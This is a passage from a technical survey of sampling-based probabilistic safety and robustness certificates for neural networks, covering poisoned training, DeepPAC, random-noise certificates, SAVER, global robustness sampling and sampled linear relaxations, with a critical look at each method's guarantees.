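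For poisoned training, repeating a one-step guarantee would require checking at each training step that θ is still in the safe set. The obvious check is to measure accuracy on trusted test data, which would reveal the damage without any barrier.

The finite-time paper obtains a guarantee for k steps under stronger assumptions. Wu and colleagues assume that the update rule is known and continuous, and only the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. For each sampled disturbance, they require the barrier condition to hold at every state in the safe set. They enforce this with algebraic methods for polynomial systems. Each scenario consists of one disturbance together with all these states, and a disturbance counts as bad if it violates the condition at any of them.

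With confidence 1 − β, a fresh disturbance is bad with probability at most ε. If the disturbances at different steps are independent, all k of them are good with probability at least

(1 − ε)ᵏ,

and the system then stays safe throughout. Wu and colleagues point out that a guarantee for each state separately doesn't directly extend in this way. Each state could have its own small set of bad disturbances, chosen for a barrier that itself depends on the sample.

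This difference matters even more for poisoning, because the attacker's changes persist. Suppose that every poisoning breaks the condition at exactly one of the 100 states that a run visits, and that these failures are spread evenly over the states. Then only 1% of the poisonings are bad at any given state, yet every run fails. If instead the same 99% of the poisonings were good at every state, 99% of the runs would end safely, however long they were. The factor (1 − ε)ᵏ would be unnecessary, because a run uses the same poisoning at every step.

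To get this stronger guarantee, the analyst would have to prove the barrier condition for all parameter vectors under each sampled poisoning. The update rule for a sampled poisoning is known if the training code is available, but the proof would have to cover a space with hundreds of thousands or millions of dimensions.

The most recent result covers unlimited time. With ε = 3%, the bound (1 − ε)ᵏ falls below 5% after 100 steps, so it is useless for a system that runs indefinitely. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) avoids this decay with a robust invariant set, a region that no admissible disturbance can push the system out of.

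They prove that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains an invariant region. The theorem requires that the dynamics be known and continuous, and that the disturbances be independent and able to come arbitrarily close to every value in a known, bounded set. Under these assumptions, if the safe set contains no invariant region, some series of disturbances will eventually drive the system out of the safe set.

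The method first computes an invariant region without sampling. It then uses a scenario program to certify that the system reaches this region safely within K steps, with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. After that, the system is safe forever, so the exponent doesn't grow with time.

In one example with two state variables, the invariant region fills 10% of the safe set, and the method certifies 87% of the safe set. From one starting point, the system needs at most two steps to reach the region, so the guarantee for all time is 0.97², or 94%. For states that need up to 15 steps, the guarantee is only 63%. In the largest of the nine test systems, which has six state variables, the certified region covers the whole safe set, but only 19% of the set has a guarantee of 80% or more.

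These assumptions fit random disturbances better than an attacker, because a poisoning is neither independent from step to step nor drawn from a fixed distribution. The invariant region is also hard to obtain. For poisoned training, it would be a set of parameter vectors that the model cannot leave under any poisoning within the radius. A barrier that exactly meets the third condition describes such a set, but finding one means solving the RCP that Taheri and colleagues replaced with samples because it was intractable.

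## The route applied to classifiers at test time

Testing a scenario for an evasion attack requires one run of the trained network instead of a whole training run, so each sample takes little compute. However, uniform samples almost never reach the corners of the perturbation ball, where attacks tend to succeed.

With the linear classifier from earlier and an image with g(x₀) = −0.1, an attacker succeeds once the radius reaches 0.001. Under uniform noise, the violation probability stays below 1% up to a radius about 41 times larger.

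Several methods therefore combine sampling with a second argument that also applies to points outside the sample. Some sample perturbations of one image, while others sample whole inputs or the ranges of values inside the network.

### Fitting a linear model inside the ball

DeepPAC, the tool of Li and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. Draw K inputs uniformly from the ball, run the network on each, and record the score differences Δᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) − f_y(x) for every wrong class i. (The function g is the largest of them.)
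2. Fit a linear function with an intercept, Δ̃ᵢ, to each difference by solving a scenario program: minimize λ subject to |Δ̃ᵢ(x) − Δᵢ(x)| ≤ λ for every sampled x and every wrong class i.
3. Maximize each Δ̃ᵢ over the entire ball. If the largest maximum plus λ is negative, the image passes.

The third step needs no sampling because, as for any linear classifier, the maximum lies at a corner of the ball and equals Δ̃ᵢ(x₀) plus δ times the sum of the absolute slopes. λ is the fitting error and β is the significance level, which Li and colleagues write as η.

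In their small example, with two inputs between −1 and 1, 2,182 draws produced the model −22.4 + 2.8x₁ − 9.1x₂ with λ = 9.8. The model is largest at (1, −1), where it equals −10.5. Adding λ gives −0.7, so the network passes.

For the linear classifier above, the fit is exact once there are enough draws to determine the coefficients. DeepPAC would then find the true radius of 0.001, even though no draw came near the worst corner, because it locates that corner by maximizing the fitted function.

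The model's worst corner is also a candidate for an attack. Li and colleagues tested a Baidu image recognition service that they could only query, using a picture of a dandelion, a radius of 5/255 and 49,600 samples. The model's maximum was above zero, so there was no certificate. When they submitted the image at that corner, the service's top label changed from "dandelion" to "sky".

### PAC robustness and PAC-model robustness

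A network is PAC robust on a ball if, with confidence 1 − β,

P[Δᵢ(x) < 0 for every wrong class i] ≥ 1 − ε.

This is the ordinary scenario guarantee. A network is PAC-model robust if there is a model Δ̃ with error λ such that, with confidence 1 − β,

P[|Δ̃ᵢ(x) − Δᵢ(x)| ≤ λ for every i] ≥ 1 − ε,

and Δ̃ᵢ(x) + λ < 0 for every i and every x in the ball.

The second property implies the first. At any x where the model is accurate to within λ, Δᵢ(x) ≤ Δ̃ᵢ(x) + λ < 0 for every wrong class, so the network classifies x correctly. With confidence 1 − β, such points have probability at least 1 − ε, which is PAC robustness with the same ε and β.

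Li and colleagues present PAC-model robustness as the stronger property, but under their definition the difference is very small. The model only has to exist, and a constant counts as a linear function with zero slopes. Suppose every Δᵢ is at most −0.01 on a share 1 − ε of the ball. If M is large enough, the constant model −M with λ = M − 0.01 meets the definition, because the band from −2M + 0.01 to −0.01 contains all those values and the model plus λ is −0.01 everywhere. So a network that is PAC robust by even a small margin is also PAC-model robust. DeepPAC is stricter in practice because it picks the model with the smallest λ, whether or not that model makes the test easy to pass.

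This choice can also reject a robust classifier. Suppose d lies between −1 and 1, and g(d) is −0.1 for negative d and −0.1 − 2d otherwise, so g never exceeds −0.1. The best linear fit is −0.6 − d, with λ = 0.5. At d = −1, the fit plus λ is +0.9, so the image fails.

DeepPAC maximizes the model's output over every perturbation in the ball, but it fits the model to the network using only samples. On a share ε of the ball, the network may differ from the model by more than λ, and an adversarial example may lie there.

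### The cost of many coefficients

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the fit for one wrong class has 786 variables, made up of 784 slopes, an intercept and λ. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the simple condition that Li and colleagues use requires about 159,000 samples, while the exact binomial formula would require about 87,500. Fitting all nine wrong classes in one program takes 7,066 variables and 1.4 million samples. Even with ε raised to 0.4, the joint program had more than 630,000 constraints and ran out of memory at 10 GB.

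DeepPAC reduces the number of samples needed by fitting each wrong class separately, then drawing fresh samples to measure a single λ for all the fitted functions together. λ is the only variable in this last step, so 1,582 samples are enough, or 688 by the exact formula.

Within each class, the tool first makes a rough fit and selects the coefficients with the largest absolute values. It then refits only these on new samples and leaves the others fixed. With 8,000 new samples, the simple condition allows 32 coefficients to vary.

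For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, DeepPAC starts with a grid of 32 × 32 cells, each 7 × 7 pixels. All pixels in a cell share one coefficient per colour. The tool splits each cell in the most important quarter into four and fits again, for six rounds with 20,000 samples each. The final step uses the remaining 1,600 of the 121,600 samples, just above the 1,582 required for λ alone.

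Because the last step uses fresh samples, the coefficients can come from any method. Li and colleagues use ordinary linear regression for the first fit on large datasets. A poor fit only makes λ larger and the certified radius smaller.

### Radii against ERAN, PROVERO and attacks

Li and colleagues ran DeepPAC on 20 networks with up to 58 million parameters: twelve for MNIST, six for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. On the MNIST networks, they compared its radii with those of three other tools. ERAN is a formal verifier that computes a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from inputs in the ball, so its radius is a true lower bound. PGD attacks give an upper bound. PROVERO tests PAC robustness statistically, without fitting a model.

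With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, PROVERO's radius was above 100/255 in most cases, often well above the radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. These adversarial examples are consistent with PROVERO's guarantee, which allows rare failures. DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between those of ERAN and PGD.

On 100 CIFAR-10 images, ERAN verified almost none at radii of 4/255 or more, while DeepPAC still certified a sizeable share. PROVERO certified a larger share than the upper bound given by PGD, and its share barely fell as the radius grew.

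These results are good evidence that the linear fit captures most of what an attacker can exploit at small radii. They don't prove that each certified ball is free of adversarial examples, because the true robust radius is unknown between the ERAN and PGD bounds. The stated confidence is also slightly too high, because a binary search over 255 brightness steps takes about eight tests. Even with new samples for each test, the chance of a false certificate somewhere in the search can reach 0.8% instead of 0.1%.

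In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, with three residual networks and five images, making ε ten times larger changed the radius by at most one brightness step, as did making β a hundred times larger. Reducing the samples for the first fit from 20,000 to 5,000 lowered the radius by up to three steps. The quality of the fit therefore affects the radius more than ε and β do. Because ε and β barely change the radius, an analyst can't judge from the radius alone how strong the guarantee is.

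On ImageNet images from ten classes, DeepPAC certified 30 and 29 of 50 images at a radius of 4/255 for two networks trained to resist attacks, taking under half an hour per image. PGD found only one adversarial example for each network, so about 20 images per network remained undecided. With all 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues fitted only the largest score difference, which is less linear, and certified 10 and 6 of 50 images.

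### Certificates for random noise

If the threat is random noise, the worst-case input doesn't matter, and plain sampling is the right method. Anderson and Sojoudi define a safety level, a linear function of the network's outputs that is nonnegative when the output is safe. For a classifier, it can be the score of the correct class minus the score of one chosen rival. They seek the highest value that the safety level meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

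An ε-cover is a set that contains the network's output with probability at least 1 − ε. The lowest safety level in the set is therefore a lower bound on the output's safety level, with at least the same probability. A scenario program searches a convex family of sets, such as all discs, for one that contains every sampled output and makes this bound as high as possible.

Finding the smallest set around the outputs first and checking its safety afterwards can fail. In one of their examples, the possible outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). An output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5, so all of these outputs are safe. The smallest disc around the triangle has its centre at (1, 0) and radius 1, so it reaches down to −1 and fails the check. A larger disc, with its centre at (1, 0.75) and radius 1.25, contains the triangle and only reaches down to −0.5,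 so it passes.

If the candidate sets are half-spaces, the problem is the margin program with the sign reversed. The best half-space has its edge parallel to the safety boundary, and the bound is the lowest sampled safety level.

Anderson and Sojoudi compared this version with PROVEN, a tool that computes linear bounds that hold over the entire ball and then uses them to analyse the effect of the noise. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, uniform noise and ε = 0.1%, the table shows the average bounds on the lead, where a positive value certifies robustness.

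| Noise radius | PROVEN | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 0.024 | 44.14 | 35.97 |
| 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 0.5 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

PROVEN's bounds collapse because errors in the linear bounds build up from layer to layer. The first two rows look inconsistent. If at least 99.9% of noisy inputs have a lead of 68.87 or more, then 101 draws would all reach it about 90% of the time. But Anderson and Sojoudi used 101 draws for ε = 25%, and the lowest lead averaged 37.12. They chose the rival class at random for each image, so the two columns may refer to different rivals. The comparison at large radii is more convincing because the bounds differ by hundreds or thousands.

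For two smaller networks, an exact solver found that adversarial examples first appear at an average radius of about 0.07. Sampling certified both networks against random noise of radius 0.1, with ε = 0.1%, so on average the certified ball contains an adversarial example. Anderson and Sojoudi take this as evidence that worst-case methods are too cautious for random noise.

They also describe a hybrid that speeds up sampling. It still samples the noise but runs only the first few layers of the network, replacing the rest with linear bounds on the output that hold for every input in the ball. The shortened network never has a higher safety level than the original, so a certificate for it also holds for the original. In networks of up to 25 layers, this cut the sampling time by nearly a factor of 100 and loosened the bound slightly.

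### The SAVER toolbox

SAVER, by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, is Python software that runs the same kind of check. The user specifies a set of allowed outputs, and the software computes each sampled output's signed distance to the edge of the set, which is negative inside and positive outside. The scenario program finds the smallest θ such that the set, enlarged by θ, contains every sampled output. The set need not be convex, because θ is the only variable. SAVER tests only a sample of the random inputs and does not check any set of inputs exhaustively.

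In one test, the software added Gaussian noise to every pixel of a handwritten 7 and checked whether an MNIST classifier still recognized it with probability 99%. The classifier failed. The scenario method used 1,251 samples, and the DKW inequality used 38,005.

A failed scenario test is weak evidence that a network misses the target, though, because a positive θ only means that at least one draw fell outside the set. A classifier that misread 0.1% of the noisy images would easily meet the 99% target, but would fail a test with 1,251 draws 71% of the time. To show that a network misses the target, the analyst has to count how many draws fall outside the set.

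Another test used TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images. The simulated aircraft started five metres off the centreline, and noise corrupted each image. The aircraft had to be within one metre of the centreline after 100 metres, with probability 90%. It failed this requirement too. The scenario method, with 126 runs, widened the tolerance to 2.25 metres, and the DKW method, with 381 runs, widened it to 1.9 metres. But Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues allowed the DKW estimate an error of ten percentage points, so the guaranteed probability of being within 1.9 metres is only 80%.

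### Sampling whole inputs

A certificate for one image does not cover other images. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) sample inputs from the data distribution and use a separate tool, which they call a robustness oracle, to handle the perturbations around each input. For each sampled input, the oracle returns a radius and the network gives its confidence in its prediction.

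A counterexample to a pair (ρ, κ) is an input with confidence at least κ and a radius below ρ. If each input is plotted by its confidence and radius, the counterexamples to one pair fill a quarter-plane. The proof uses an ε-net, a sample that contains a point from every such quarter-plane of probability ε or more. If the sample is an ε-net and contains no counterexample to (ρ, κ), then counterexamples to that pair have probability below ε. This holds for all pairs at once, so the analyst can use a single sample to find the lowest radius at every confidence level.

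The required number of samples depends on the VC dimension of the quarter-planes, which is 2 regardless of the size of the images or the network. Confident predictions may be rare, so Blohm and colleagues divide ε by p_min, a lower limit on the share of inputs with confidence at least κ. With ε = 0.01% and p_min = 1%, at most 1% of the confident inputs have a radius below ρ, and guaranteeing this at 99% confidence takes 989,534 samples. For a single κ fixed in advance, the one-variable scenario formula would require only 459 inputs above that confidence level. The difference comes from covering all pairs of κ and ρ and from the loose constants in the ε-net bound.

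The meaning of the certificate depends on the oracle. Blohm and colleagues used auto_LiRPA, a formal verifier, for some networks. It covers every perturbation within the radius it returns, so only the inputs are sampled. For other networks they used PGD, which returns the distance to the nearest adversarial example it finds. The guarantee then limits how often PGD would succeed at a smaller distance on a new input, but a better attack might succeed at a much smaller distance. The largest network they checked with auto_LiRPA has 1.7 million parameters, and the largest with PGD has 9.5 million.

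Forty networks were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the certificates were compared with held-out test images in 230 runs. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of those runs, including 78 of the 80 that used auto_LiRPA.

This is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover these runs. Blohm and colleagues didn't have a million fresh images, so they added Gaussian noise to the images in a validation set. They prove that if the sampling distribution differs from the real one by a total variation distance Λ (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the 1% bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). A shift of 0.1% raises the bound to 12%, and a shift of 0.5% makes it useless. A simple program could probably tell noisy copies from real images almost every time, so Λ is likely to be close to 1. The theorem would still help if the noise hardly changed the distribution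 of radii and confidence levels, since the proof uses only these, but nobody measured that change.

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) samples both the inputs and the perturbations. The inputs come from a probabilistic program, a generative model that produces new examples of a class. An input counts as robust if random perturbations change its prediction with probability at most t. The result is a curve showing the share of robust inputs for each t.

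Small values of t are hard to check by plain sampling because failures are rare. One remedy in the paper is to assume the margin between the scores is normally distributed and calculate the tail probability. The other is multilevel splitting, which keeps the samples closest to failure, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this until some copies fail. Splitting is more accurate but too slow to run on every input, so the method uses it to calibrate the quicker estimate. Neither technique checks every point in any part of the ball, so the curve can be high even if every input has an adversarial example next to it.

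### Sampling the ranges inside the network

Sampling can also be used inside a formal verifier. Many verifiers use linear relaxation, which bounds each ReLU unit between two straight lines. The lines depend on the range of values that can enter the unit. If the range runs from l below zero to u above zero, the upper line rises from height 0 at l to height u at u. A wider range leaves more space between the lines and the true function. Verifiers calculate ranges that are guaranteed to contain every possible input to the unit, but these tend to become much too wide in deep layers.

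Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, instead estimate each unit's input range from the lowest and highest values it receives over a set of random draws. The verifier then combines the lines that bound each unit's activation into one linear bound on the output, and minimizes that bound over every perturbation in the ball. In a toy network with two inputs, the true minimum output is −33.0. The standard relaxation, CROWN, gives −42, and sampled ranges give −34.4.

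The result is a valid lower bound for any perturbation that keeps every unit within its sampled range. The first theorem of Marzari and colleagues guarantees that the bound holds for a chosen share of the ball, but it uses a formula for one sampled limit, and each range has two. To cover 99.9% of draws with 99% confidence, one range needs about 6,600 draws, while the formula gives 4,603.

The share also shrinks as the network grows. With the 350,000 draws used in their experiments, their formula covers about 93% of the ball at 99% confidence for a network with 2,048 hidden units, and none of it for one with 45,000. All the ranges together form one convex program with two variables per unit, and applying the scenario theorem to that program raises the shares to about 98.8% and 74%. But if the analyst used the same 350,000 draws only to check the final prediction and found no failures, the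 guarantee would cover more than 99.99% of the ball. The method therefore guarantees a smaller share than plain sampling. Its advantage, like DeepPAC's, is that the relaxation extends to corners that the draws never reach.

A second theorem is meant to remove the exceptions. It uses extreme value theory, which describes how the lowest and highest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the two lowest values, the theorem lowers the limit from Y₁ to

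Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where a is a number estimated from the spread of the low values, and p is the chance that the new limit is still too high. The upper limit gets a similar correction. With m units and two limits for each, all ranges are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp, and the final bound then holds for every perturbation.

This relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of draws goes to infinity. A bigger problem is that a useful guarantee would require much larger corrections than those reported. Marzari and colleagues report average corrections of about 8% to 10% of the lowest sampled value, calculated with p = 0.01. For 2,048 units, 2mp is then about 41, so the theorem guarantees nothing. To reach 99% for the whole network, p would have to be about 0.0000024, which makes the corrections at least 4,000 times larger. The ranges would then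 probably be far wider than those of the ordinary verifier.

Marzari and colleagues nevertheless state a confidence of at least 99% for their certified radii. These are averages over ten images:

| Network (ReLU) | CROWN, worst case | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | Sampled ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 units | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 units | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
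| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 units | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 units | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

The larger radii may well be correct, but the evidence for them is empirical. On one MNIST image, Marzari and colleagues used an exact solver to calculate the true range of each of the ten outputs. Their bounds contained all ten ranges and were tighter than those of the worst-case method.

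They also added sampled ranges to the verifier α,β-CROWN and ran it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions. On two sets of image problems, the original verifier left 8 of 96 cases undecided within the time limit. With sampled ranges, it classified all eight as safe and finished both sets in less than a third of the time. There is no exact answer to compare with for those eight cases.
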